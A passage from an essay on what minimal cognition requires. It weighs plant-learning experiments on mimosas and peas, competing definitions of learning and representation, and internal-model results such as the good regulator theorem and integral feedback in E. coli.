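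### Mimosas and peas

*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when something disturbs it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe a 2014 experiment in which Monica Gagliano and colleagues dropped potted mimosas 15 centimetres in seven series of 60 falls. The falls did no harm, and the leaves had stopped closing by the end of the first series. Plants in dim light, for which losing light by folding their leaves matters most, habituated faster. The effect lasted up to 28 days. According to Lee's *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, the experimenters ruled out both sensory adaptation and fatigue.

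If they are right, mimosas already meet the learning criterion. Further experiments could show that plants learn in more sophisticated ways, but not that they are any more cognitive by that definition. Even so, both sides have given more attention to a claim about associative learning in the garden pea.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in the dark at the base of Y-shaped tubes. Peas grow towards light, and a breeze alone does not seem to influence their direction. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew from one arm of the tube for 90 minutes. A blue light came on 30 minutes before the fan stopped and stayed on for an hour. The fan and the light were in the same arm for some plants and in opposite arms for others. The light also moved between the arms, so plants could not succeed by always growing to the same side.

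On the fourth day there was no light. The plants left in still air all grew towards the arm where they had last received light. The rest had a fan placed so that they would grow towards the other arm if they had learned the signal. This happened in 62 per cent of the plants trained with fan and light together (8 of 13) and 69 per cent of those trained with the two apart (9 of 13). Attraction to wind alone could not explain both results, because the first group had to grow towards the fan and the second away from it.

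Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer with no other part in the study scored the plants in random order, whereas the original experimenters did their own scoring.

| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light together: plants compared | 23 | 121 |
| Difference between fan and no fan | p = 0.0027 | p = 0.335 |
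| Fan and light apart: plants compared | 22 | 82 |
| Difference between fan and no fan | p = 0.0017 | p = 0.387 |
| Growth without a fan | Always towards the last light | Slight tendency towards the last light |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect. Gagliano and colleagues' small p-values therefore suggest that the fan made a difference, but they do not show that the plants had learned what it meant. Markel points out that the fan might interfere with a plant's tendency to grow towards the last light, in which case about half of the plants would go each way. In the original study, 17 of 26 plants grew the way the fan "predicted". Tossing a coin for each plant would give 17 or more about one time in twelve, so interference is hard to tell from learning on those 26 plants alone. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo relay Gagliano's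 view that an even split is the wrong comparison, because untrained plants grow towards the last light. But comparing trained plants with untrained ones only tests whether the fan had an effect, and does not rule out interference.

Markel's experiment could not settle this either. Even in still air, his plants showed little tendency to follow the last light, so there was little for a fan to disrupt or for learning to overcome. He also had to discard about 40 per cent of them for growing too fast or too slowly, and he used a different variety because the original was unavailable.

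Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, argue that Markel's test was unsuitable because his light did not reliably make peas bend. Pavlov could train dogs with food because food reliably made them salivate. They suspect that light leaked between the mazes in Markel's growth cabinet, whereas their own mazes stood well apart in a dark room. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, compares the two set-ups and denies that the differences can explain his result. If Gagliano and colleagues are right, his study is weak evidence against learning in peas. But it still did not reproduce the original result, so the case for learning would rest on the original experiment.

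Later attempts have done little to clarify whether plants learn. A University of Murcia group that includes Calvo tried to repeat the experiment, and MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that any replication must solve, from germinating the seeds to designing the apparatus. The university also describes a pre-registered replication (one in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance) with time-lapse cameras and seeds from the original team. It says the opaque mazes hide how the plants grow and make it impossible to accept or reject the claim that they learn. The group deserves credit for saying this, since Calvo has argued in print that plants learn.

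*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* makes the newer claim that, after a single session pairing ultrasound with drought stress, one stimulus produced the gene activity that normally follows the other, even five days later. The study measured gene activity rather than growth, so it does not replicate the pea experiment. Its result also needs independent confirmation, especially given the field's record. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results in the plant conditioning studies it covered, most of them from the 1960s.

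*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* suggests that disputes about plant intelligence are more about interpretation than evidence. This fits the dispute over the mimosa, whose habituation few people deny. It doesn't fit the dispute over peas, because nobody yet knows whether they do what Gagliano and colleagues reported.

### Change that seems too cheap

A definition of learning must also deal with things that almost nobody would call cognitive. Rubber containing carbon particles, such as that in car tyres, is harder to stretch the first time than the second. After several stretches its resistance levels off, and if it rests for long enough, some of the resistance returns. Decline with repetition and partial recovery are the same two hallmarks that Nishi and colleagues' model reproduces. If the rubber has not learned, then learning takes more than registering, keeping and later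 showing the effects of an event in a loose sense.

Davies (2017), in *What is Learning?*, offers a stricter definition. An episode is a better example of learning the more of these features it has:

- the change affects how the system represents or processes information;
- the change is for the purpose of more effective action later;
- the change is a response to what the system experiences;
- the system makes the change itself.

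Information here means anything that stands for something else in the workings of the system. This excludes the rubber, because nothing in it uses the loss of stiffness as a sign of earlier stretching. For the same reason, Davies excludes a memory-foam mattress, a sharpened knife, a callus and a muscle that has grown through exercise. Only an outside observer, such as a detective, could infer from a hollow in the mattress that somebody had lain there.

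Immune memory meets the learning criterion. After an infection, the body keeps cells that recognise the invader and respond faster if it returns. Davies counts these cells' receptors as a kind of sensory apparatus and compares autoimmune disease to learning too much. He also includes the Venus flytrap, whose leaf closes only if something touches its hairs twice within about 20 seconds, so the plant must keep a trace of the first touch until the second. After 20 seconds the trace is gone, and the next touch counts as a first touch. Colaço (2023), in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, warns that storing information does not by itself amount to memory. One could exclude the flytrap by requiring a learned change to outlast the task at hand.

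Davies's definition is also loose elsewhere because it treats learning as a matter of degree. He accepts that drinking coffee to clear one's head is a decent example of learning, lacking only one feature, that experience causes the change. A criterion for cognition needs a clearer boundary.

Even if the criterion required associative learning, simple networks of genes could meet it. Genes can switch one another on and off, and researchers have simulated such networks and conditioned them much as Pavlov conditioned dogs. For example, a hypothetical network could have two signals, "food" and "tone", and two genes, a response gene and a memory gene. The response gene is active when food is present, or when the tone is present and the memory gene is on. The memory gene switches on when food and tone occur together, and then keeps itself on.

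At first, the network responds to food but not to the tone alone. After one pairing, it responds to the tone alone. Presenting food and tone only at separate times doesn't produce this change, so the network passes the standard control for associative learning. The pairing moves one gene from one stable state to the other, like a light switch, without changing any of the network's rules. The table sorts these cases by three increasingly demanding requirements.

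| Case | Lasting change caused by experience | The system uses the trace as information | One event comes to produce the response to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched rubber | Yes | No | No |
| Immune memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slime mould on a quinine bridge | Yes | Probably | No |
| Simulated gene network | Yes | Depends on what it controls | Yes |
| Rat trained with a tone and a shock | Yes | Yes | Yes |

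If the learning must be associative, immune memory and the slime mould no longer qualify, but a network that amounts to a switch still does. To exclude the network, a defender of the learning criterion could require that the system learn about cues nobody had prepared it for, lose the association when it no longer holds, and show blocking. Each requirement is reasonable, but they raise the threshold towards animals with brains, whereas Ginsburg and Jablonka want learners without neurons to count.

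The defender could instead accept that immune systems and slime moulds are cognitive. This is consistent, but the word may then carry very little information. Colaço describes the worry that calling such a system cognitive only praises it as worth investigating. He thinks a defender can escape this worry if research on unusual systems changes how scientists understand human cognition or leads to new discoveries about it. Research on habituation may do so, since a mechanism common to cells and brains would be an important discovery. Research on the flytrap seems much less likely to teach anyone about human thought.

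### Representation with content of its own

Adams would require representation as well as learning. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote and criticise his view that cognition requires inner states such as beliefs, which involve concepts and can be true or false. A plant that folds its leaves carries information about the cold, in the sense that the folding correlates with the cold, but it doesn't believe that it is cold and cannot be mistaken about it.

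Lee sets out a more moderate version that does not mention belief. On this view, cognition is computation over representations with non-derived content. The word "rain" has derived content because it gets its meaning from how English speakers use it, whereas a thought about rain seems not to need a reader to give it meaning. Lee cites two considerations in favour of the requirement: theories of this kind have explained a great deal about human and animal minds, and they keep cognition separate from the behaviour it causes. That separation matters for the learning criterion because experimenters usually detect learning by a change in behaviour, and the same kind of change could have a cognitive cause in a rat and a non-cognitive cause in a plant.

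Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that Adams confuses what needs explaining with a particular explanation of it. We can observe whether a plant anticipates sunrise, as one species of mallow does when it turns its leaves eastward overnight, without first deciding whether it uses representations to do so. Calling the behaviour non-cognitive because it lacks representations assumes, without argument, that theories that explain cognition without them are wrong. They add that few animals may have concepts in Adams's sense, so his requirement could leave humans as the only cognitive creatures.

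The point about animals works against Adams but not against Lee's moderate version, because an animal could have an inner state that represents a predator without having the concept of a predator. The charge of begging the question is weaker than it sounds, since a definition that leaves out representation begs the question against Adams just as much. Plant roots turn away from salt even though gravity would take them down into it. This might show that the plant weighs several kinds of information, but Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that it might show only that a strong salt signal overrides gravity. Such a plant would be no more capable than the learners that simply add up their cues.

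Lee grants, for the sake of argument, that plants lack the right representations, and recommends asking how they resemble undoubted cognisers. This is more useful for studying plants than for deciding whether learning is sufficient for cognition. But requiring content need not conflict with emphasizing learning, because content may come from learning.

### Dretske's argument

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued for such a connection in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He started from the observation that something can have a meaning and also have effects that don't depend on that meaning. If a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note, the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Similarly, a brain state might indicate something in the world and move muscles, even though what it indicates makes no difference to the movement.

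Dretske thought learning could make the meaning of a brain state part of the explanation of behavior. Suppose a young jay eats an orange butterfly and gets sick. A state of its brain occurs when it sees that wing pattern, and therefore indicates that such a butterfly is present. The sickness connects this state to turning away. Had the state occurred with green caterpillars instead, the sickness would not have linked it to avoiding butterflies. The next time the jay sees such a butterfly, the state causes the jay to turn away, and it does so because of what it indicates.

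When a moth hears a bat, a nerve cell in its ear indicates the bat and causes the moth to dive. The connection between the cell and the dive formed under genetic control as the moth grew, before it had met any bats, so what the cell indicates to this moth had no part in forming it. Past moths with similar wiring survived and left descendants, which explains why moths like this one exist. But Dretske did not think this history gave the meaning of this moth's own state any role in what the moth does.

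Dretske's argument gives a reason why guidance by an individual's own past should matter to cognition, which the contrast with fixed reaction alone did not. Such guidance lets an inner state guide behaviour because of what the state means. But the argument works only for learning in which the consequences of behaviour, or the events that a cue predicts, shape the connection between state and behaviour. Habituation, as biologists usually describe it, depends only on repetition, so a slime mould's habituation to quinine does not depend on whether the quinine harmed it. Rubber also softens with repetition, and there is no more reason to attribute meaning to habituation than to rubber. Dretske's argument therefore supports a stricter learning criterion than Ginsburg and Jablonka's.

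Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, think that natural selection can give an inner state a meaning of its own. They would say that the function of the moth's nerve cell is to indicate bats, because such cells did so for the moth's ancestors. If they are right, learning is only one source of meaning, and someone who requires meaning for cognition need not require learning.

### The requirement of life

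Enactivism adds a different requirement. It holds that cognition consists in the activity by which an organism maintains itself in its surroundings. Lee describes enactivists as seeing a continuity between the simplest biological interactions and the most complex minds, with no representations in the simplest cases. A living cell has to take in food and repair itself or it will fall apart, so events can be good or bad for it, which they can't be for the rubber. On this view, a system that learns but has no life to maintain only imitates cognition.

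This requirement excludes the simulated gene network for an intelligible reason, but it doesn't clearly count plants as cognitive. Some enactivists accept that plants are cognitive, while others doubt it. One variant Lee mentions defines cognition by how a nervous system regulates itself, which would exclude slime moulds as well.

Functionalists reply that a process is mental because of what it does, not what it consists of, just as a mousetrap can be wood or plastic as long as it catches mice. Davies applies this to learning. He finds learning in immune systems, computer programs and even theatre companies, so he rejects any requirement that a learner be biological, let alone neural. He does require a learner to pursue goals or preferences, though these may be implicit. This requirement captures part of what enactivists care about, because it means that learning must serve a purpose.

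An enactivist can answer that a simulated organism has nothing to lose, just as a simulated stomach digests nothing. The comparison may not hold for learning, which seems more like calculating than digesting. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a program that gets better at chess really does get better. The enactivist therefore has to argue that learning only amounts to cognition when something is at stake for the learner. If "at stake" means that the system must keep certain conditions within limits in order to continue, an engineer could in principle build such a machine. If it means being biologically alive, the functionalist can fairly ask what metabolism adds once a non-living system does everything else. Enactivists offer an explanation of why organisms learn, but they have not shown that nothing else could learn in the relevant way.

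### Cognition without learning

The learning criterion also makes learning necessary for cognition. Whether this is plausible depends on whether a system must have learned something in the past, be able to learn something new, or be learning at this moment. These conditions usually occur together, but not always.

Hardly anyone would require a system to be learning at a given moment to count as cognitive. A driver on a familiar road may learn nothing for several minutes while still thinking. Ginsburg and Jablonka word the criterion in terms of whether a system can learn.

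A patient who can still think but can no longer learn anything lasting would be a counterexample to that version. Henry Molaison came close. After a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could still hold a conversation and solve problems, but he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He is not a counterexample, because he got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. It is easy, though, to imagine a patient who has lost this ability too and can still add 17 and 26. Such a patient would plainly be cognitive, so the natural repair is to count past learning as well. Whether past learning counts also determines what we should say about a trained network whose weights no longer change.

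A duplicate with no history presents the opposite problem. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and starts writing an essay. It has never learned anything, but it can learn as easily as Davidson could, so it meets the criterion as worded. Under Dretske's argument, none of its inner states means anything yet, because no experience of its own has connected them to behaviour. Many people find it hard to believe that a creature that can discuss philosophy becomes cognitive only as it gathers experience. Others reply that intuitions about impossible coincidences are poor evidence. The fused slime mould is useful here because it actually exists and, like the duplicate, has a habit that its own experience did not produce.

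| | Has learned | Can learn | Is learning now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver on a familiar road | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Imagined patient | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson's duplicate, at first | No | Yes | No |
| Imagined animal with only innate abilities | No | No | No |

A criterion that requires either past learning or the ability to learn covers the driver, the patient and the duplicate. It still excludes an animal that cannot learn but acts well on innate abilities alone. Actual animals may all be able to learn something, if only to habituate, so this case may have to be imaginary too. Räz gives a reason to accept this exclusion when he argues that an agent must have control over its behaviour and that it acquires control by learning. In one of his examples, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a program has to move to the same place to block it. The program starts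 without any links between the arrows and the moves, and rewards for successful blocks gradually strengthen the right links. If the programmers had built in these links from the start, the program would block just as well, but the programmers would have control over its behaviour instead of the program.

But Räz is writing about agency, and accepts that newborn babies are not yet agents. It would be much stranger to say that a creature has no cognition just because it was born with its skills. Desert ants wander a long way for food and then run almost straight home, by tracking the distance and direction of each part of the journey. Suppose an ant were born with this ability and could never improve it or learn anything else. It would still combine many past movements into an estimate of where its nest is and act on it. This looks more like cognition than a slime mould's growing tolerance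 of quinine does.

The ant's estimate of where its nest is lasts only for one trip, and the way the ant computes it never changes. A defender of the learning criterion could still say that the ant learns the nest's location on each trip, but then the flytrap's record of a single touch would seem to count as learning too.

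## What it takes to have an internal model

The ant's estimate of where its nest lies looks more like an internal model than something the ant has learned. The ant steers by this estimate, but it is only a running total of the ant's movements, and many people who think cognition requires a model mean something richer.

The idea of an internal model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism might carry in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out several actions on the model, choose the best and prepare for situations before they arose. One of Craik's examples of a model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. Its parts move in the same relations as the tides, so an operator can turn the handle and read off next year's tides, even though the machine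 looks nothing like the sea.

Craik's proposal combines several features that can also occur apart. The weakest is covariation, in which the states of one thing vary with the states of another, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. Mirroring is stronger, because the inner structure must also change in the way the outer system changes. Let f be the rule that takes the outer system from one state to the next, g the corresponding rule for the inner structure, and h the function that assigns an inner state to each outer state s. Mirroring requires that, for every s,

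h(f(s)) = g(h(s)).

An inner structure mirrors an outer system when one gets the same inner state either by letting the outer system move on a step and then looking up the matching inner state, or by looking up the inner state first and letting that move on a step. The shadow of a swinging pendulum mirrors the pendulum in this sense. The strongest feature is detached running, in which the inner structure goes on mirroring the outer system without input from it. The tide predictor and a biological clock in constant darkness can do this, but a shadow cannot.

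None of these features guarantees that the system uses the structure, as an internal model requires, or that it can try out alternatives.

If someone could prove that every successful organism must have a model, the weak version of the model criterion would exclude very little. Thobani documents in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists sometimes cite two mathematical results as such a proof. Both results come from the study of regulation, which means keeping something within limits despite disturbances.

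### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from their theorem that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. If so, all efficient learners would form models, and the learning and model criteria would seldom give different results.

The theorem concerns a set S of events in the system to be regulated, a set R of responses and a set Z of outcomes. Conant and Ashby make these assumptions:

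- each event in S has a fixed probability;
- an event and a response together determine the outcome;
- a regulator is a list of probabilities, one for each response to each event;
- the best regulators are those that make the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), as low as possible.

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all the best regulators produce the same spread of outcomes.

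Suppose that the events are outside temperatures, the responses are things a controller can do, and the outcome is the temperature of a room.

| Outside | Heat | Do nothing | Open the window | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 20° | 10° | 10° | 0° |
| 20° | 30° | 20° | 20° | 10° |
| 30° | 40° | 30° | 30° | 20° |

A controller that heats at 10°, does nothing at 20° and cools at 30° keeps the room at 20° in any weather, so the entropy is zero. Another controller that tossed a coin at 20° to decide whether to open the window would do equally well.

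The proof starts by supposing that one of the best regulators sometimes gets two different outcomes from the same event. A designer could then shift a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, which would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy. This is impossible because the regulator was already one of the best. All the responses it uses for one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the designer can keep one and discard the rest without changing the outcome. The result is a regulator with exactly one response for each event, which is a function from S to R. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest kind of optimal regulator, and they call it a model because its responses are the system's events "seen through a mapping".

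They admit that other optimal regulators, such as the coin-tosser, are not models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem therefore does not apply to every good regulator, despite its title.

The bigger difficulty is how little the function contains. For the room, it consists of three instructions: heat at 10°, do nothing at 20°, cool at 30°. The designer needed all twelve temperatures in the table to find these instructions, but the controller can follow them without the table. It has no information about what heating would do on a hot day or how the weather changes from one day to the next. A regulator need not even covary with what it regulates. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that every putt goes in. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one angle,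 say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant function is still a function, so the putter counts as a model of the hole's position by the theorem's standard.

Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a room at a constant 60° would score perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a version by John Wentworth that maximises expected utility instead, so that some outcomes are better than others. This fixes the goal but leaves the "model" as thin as before. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) goes further. Its regulator must store information in a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it faces. It can't just store a response, because it doesn't yet know which one it will need. If the possible tasks vary enough, the best small memory has to hold what the information implies about the state of the system. A bird that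 notices a cat, a puddle and some seeds is in this position if it can't tell whether it will next be thirsty, hungry or in danger. This version gives an organism a reason to keep track of the world, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that of a creature with one simple task.

### The internal model principle

The room controller senses a disturbance before it affects the room. Conant and Ashby thought this was the better method. Their example is a cow in icy air, whose nerves detect the cold at the skin and raise its blood temperature before the blood cools. Many regulators instead respond to the error itself, and the internal model principle applies to these.

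Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the classic version in 1976, for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. They considered disturbances that follow a fixed law and do not die away, such as one that stays constant or oscillates at one frequency. The controller must eventually bring the error to zero, even if the properties of the regulated system change slightly. Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller has to use feedback from the error and contain a component that can generate signals of the same form as the disturbance, with a copy of that component for each quantity it regulates.

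A draughty room shows how this works. Let x be the room's departure from the desired temperature, u the effect of the heater and d the effect of the draught:

dx/dt = −x + u + d.

Suppose that d is −6. If the heater responds in proportion to the present error, with u = −2x, the room settles at x = −2, two degrees too cold, because without an error there would be no heating. Now give the controller an integrator, which keeps a running total z of the error, with dz/dt = x, and set u = −2z. The total stops changing only when x is zero, so the room must settle at exactly the right temperature. By then z has reached −3, which keeps the heater at 6 and cancels the draught. This still works if someone improves the insulation, because the total keeps changing as long as any error remains.

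The draught follows the law dd/dt = 0, and once the error is zero the integrator follows the law dz/dt = 0, which makes it the internal model. Its state depends on the size of the draught and stays constant while the draught does. It even passes the test of detached running, since a settled controller would keep the heater at 6 if its error signal were cut off. But it captures only one fact about the draught's behaviour, that the draught does not change. For a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period, which is much more like a clock.

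Later versions cover many more systems but rest on strong assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines one version in which the controller must ignore the regulated system whenever everything is on target. A controller that has to hold a noisy system within a margin can't do this, because it must keep reacting to the noise. This version also assumes that each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice. They stress that the "model" is a mapping in the theorist's description of the two systems and need not be a separate mechanism inside the controller.

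### Models that nothing uses

Thobani worries that mappings are too easy to find. Suppose a bicycle with a suspension spring rides over ground whose rise halves at each step until the ground is level. Each height of the ground gives the spring a particular length, so the spring's length follows a rule, as the ground does. Thobani argues that the spring meets every formal condition for containing a model of the ground. But it mirrors the ground only as a shadow mirrors a pendulum, and the correspondence ends if the rider lifts the wheel.

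One could reply by requiring the controller to have no contact with the environment while things are going well. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock then stays put, and a regular process inside it, such as radioactive emission, serves as a clock. The rock's position records the first wave and the clock records how many waves have followed, so together they determine the height of the present wave. A theorist can sort the combinations of position and clock reading into a "high" group and a "low" group. The rock then moves between the groups in step with the waves, although no wave after the first touches it.

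Thobani adds that nobody could use the rock to predict waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and sorting them would take an infinite list. That seems too strong for waves this simple, since someone who could read the clock as a number would only have to check whether it was odd or even. But that person would be making the prediction, and nothing in the rock depends on whether its states match the waves.

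His remedy is to require that an agent use the model's variables as predictions, and that the match between model and world help explain the agent's success. The integrator meets this test fairly well. Its stored total stands in for the draught, which explains how the heating can continue once the error is gone. The spring needs no stand-in for the ground, because the ground is always pressing on it. Having a model is necessary for cognition but not sufficient, so accepting the integrator as a model does not make heating systems cognitive. It does mean that the weak version of the criterion excludes rather little.

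### Governors and bacteria

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines controls their speed without even an integrator. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor controls the engine without representing anything. Engine speed and arm angle continuously determine each other, and he thought "representation" was too crude a term for that relationship. William Bechtel replied that the angle does stand for the speed, because the angle varies with the speed and the valve responds to the angle. Both describe the machinery correctly, but they disagree about whether covariation and use are enough for a representation.

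The internal model principle doesn't help decide whether a simple governor has an internal model, because such a governor never removes the error completely. A heavier load requires more steam, so the valve must open wider, which means the arms must hang lower and the engine must turn more slowly. The governor has no stored total of past error that could hold the valve wider open at the original speed. If Thobani's standard is right, the governor fails it for the same reason the spring does, because the engine is always there to set the angle of the arms.

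The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which van Duijn and colleagues count as minimally cognitive when it swims towards better conditions, is harder to dismiss. It alternates between swimming straight and tumbling, which points it in a new direction. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, cite an estimate of 8,000 receptors in its sensing network and describe two feedback cycles at different speeds, which together let it compare chemical levels over time. A much simplified version of the mechanism is

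a = m − c

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a),

where c is the concentration of an attractive chemical and a is the activity of an enzyme that promotes tumbling. The variable m stands for chemical tags on the receptors, and k sets how fast the tags change. Let a₀, the normal activity, be 5. If c jumps from 0 to 3, the activity falls to 2 and the cell swims straight for longer. Tags then build up from 5 to 8, and the activity returns to exactly 5. Whatever the new concentration, the cell ends up tumbling at its normal rate.

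The tags are an integrator, as Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues pointed out in 2000. The year before, Uri Alon and colleagues had found that the return to normal remained nearly exact when they greatly changed the amount of one of the proteins involved, as one would expect from integral feedback.

The internal model principle therefore implies that the cell contains a model of its surroundings in which the concentration is constant. The cell steers by the errors of this model. If the concentration rises at a steady rate q, the tags never catch up, and the activity settles at a₀ − q/k, below its normal level a₀. The cell therefore tumbles less for as long as it swims towards more of the chemical. This comparison of present and past works only because the tags correspond to the recent past, which is a reasonable case for an internal model in the weak sense. But nothing suggests that the cell can run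 the mechanism on a concentration it has not encountered, or compare a tumble with a swim before making either.

The swimming alone would not have shown even this much. Brancazio and Meyer describe oil droplets that follow a gradient of acidity and can find the shortest way through a maze. A reaction at the droplet's surface propels it, and the gradient outside sets its direction. Droplets also leave trails of waste that affect where they go next, much as a slime mould leaves slime and avoids ground it has already searched. But the slime mould stops avoiding its slime when no unexplored ground is left, and the droplets show no such flexibility. The slime mould can use its slime as a record of where it has been, and the slime's only obvious flaw as an internal model is that it lies outside the body. Some philosophers would not require a model to be inside the body, because they think what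 matters about a memory is how the system uses it.

### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

Virgo and colleagues rework the good regulator theorem using a different notion of model. They ask whether an observer could consistently treat the regulator's states as beliefs about the system it regulates, rather than whether the regulator behaves like that system.

A thermostat, for example, might be meant to keep a room between 19° and 21°. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when it reads 21° and on when it reads 19°, and otherwise leaves it alone. Once the cycle is under way, the heater is on only at 19° or 20° and off only at 20° or 21°. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19° or 20°, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20° or 21°.

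These beliefs also change sensibly. If the room is at 19° or 20° and the heater runs for one step, the room must reach 20° or 21°. If the reading is then 21°, this rules out 20°, the heater turns off, and the new belief, "20° or 21°", includes the truth. If the reading is 20°, the heater stays on and the belief stays at "19° or 20°", which is correct but vaguer than the reading justifies. Virgo and colleagues allow such forgetting, as long as the new belief never excludes a possibility that is consistent with the evidence.

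The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in steps. An agent and its environment can together stay within an acceptable range indefinitely, from some starting point, if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to the agent that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The theorem requires no assumption about simplicity, and the agent need not sense everything in its environment. The range can also concern the agent's own body, so an animal that keeps its blood warm counts as having a model of its surroundings.

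Virgo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this generality. The observer has to choose what counts as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves it, so the model depends partly on the observer's choices. Even a doorstop qualifies, because the observer can assign its only state the permanent belief that all is well with the door, whereas the beliefs attributed to a detective would change with every clue.

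If an agent had a model whenever it could be interpreted this way, anything that succeeded at a task of this kind would meet the weak criterion. The theorem is more useful for asking how much the attributed beliefs depend on the agent's state, which is a question of degree rather than yes or no. The thermostat ranks slightly above the doorstop on this scale and far below the detective. Virgo and colleagues say this difference needs much more work, so nobody can yet use it to separate agents that have a model from those that don't.

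### Behaviour without a designed model

In robotics, the dispute is about what intelligent-looking behaviour requires. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry", meaning that a system could hardly solve them without inner stand-ins for things in the world. Randall Beer answered with simulated robots. He gave them small neural networks and had a program repeatedly keep and vary the ones that performed best. According to Brancazio and Meyer, the resulting agents could judge which gaps they would fit through, handle objects and tell circles from diamonds.

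Nobody had built a circle detector into these networks, and Beer asked whether they contained one at all. In 2003 he analysed one agent in detail and found that it moved back and forth beneath a falling object before catching it or moving away. The agent's ability to tell the shapes apart depended on its movements as well as its network, so searching the network alone would miss part of the explanation.

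Brancazio and Meyer describe the early agents as having no representational capacities. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the agents did not manipulate symbols and that no designer gave them a model. Evolution could still have produced inner states that correspond to features of the task. In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams studied an agent that had to compare a falling object with an earlier one. They could follow task-relevant information through the system to the decision it produced, and they could also explain the same agent with the mathematics of dynamical systems, without mentioning information. Because the earlier object was gone, some trace of it had to remain in the network or in the agent's position. In the task with the circle and the diamond, the objects stayed in view, so the agent did not need to keep such a trace.

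Beer's agents are therefore good evidence against inferring a model from behaviour, which is mostly how Brancazio and Meyer use them, but weaker evidence that models are absent. Brancazio and Meyer also share Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's objection to building an explanation of cognition into its definition. They start from function instead, and treat behaviour as cognitive when it coordinates sensing and movement to meet the system's own needs. On that view, a bacterium qualifies and a droplet doesn't, regardless of what is inside them.

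Miłkowski (2017), in *Is Empiricism Empirically False?*, goes further and drops the sensing requirement. He draws on the hypothesis that the first nervous systems evolved to coordinate sheets of muscle rather than to link senses to movements. In support, he cites a simulation of a tube-shaped animal whose body wall consists of excitable cells. Patterns of activity spread through the wall and could coordinate the whole body, although the animal has no sense organs and receives no input from outside. Miłkowski counts such a system as minimally cognitive under a definition that requires a nervous system, or something equivalent, to preserve its own organisation in a way that helps the organism. He grants that his argument fails under a different definition.

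He agrees with those who say that animals have no representations if they can only move towards or away from a stimulus, and he holds that the simulated animal gets information about its own muscles but none about its surroundings. His case therefore does not rest on models of the outside world. The activity in the wall is not a model of the animal's own body either, although a defender of the weak model criterion could claim that it is. The activity matches the contractions because it causes them, as the position of a light switch matches whether the lamp is on. To count as a model, it would have to stand in for the body in some further process, and the simulation has no such process.

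Miłkowski leaves aside the debate about innate knowledge, but his example is relevant to it. The coordination comes from how the cells are arranged, and no experience has shaped it. If a later animal did use such activity to keep track of its own body, it could have an internal model from birth, as the imagined ant does, without having learned it.

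## The stricter criterion of simulating actions not taken

An internal model in the weak sense can be as simple as the running total in a heating controller. Corcoran and colleagues set a much stricter criterion, that a cognitive system must be capable of counterfactual inference. They reach it through the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical theory of how living things stay alive.

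### Surprise and free energy

A living thing can survive in only a few of the conditions it might end up in. In the theory, a creature "expects" the conditions its kind normally lives in, though it need not be conscious of doing so. The surprise of a sensory state is −ln p, where p is the probability of that state for that kind of creature. A state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and a state with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of about 2.3. Being on dry land is very surprising for a fish but not for a cat. A creature that keeps its average surprise low therefore stays in conditions it can survive.

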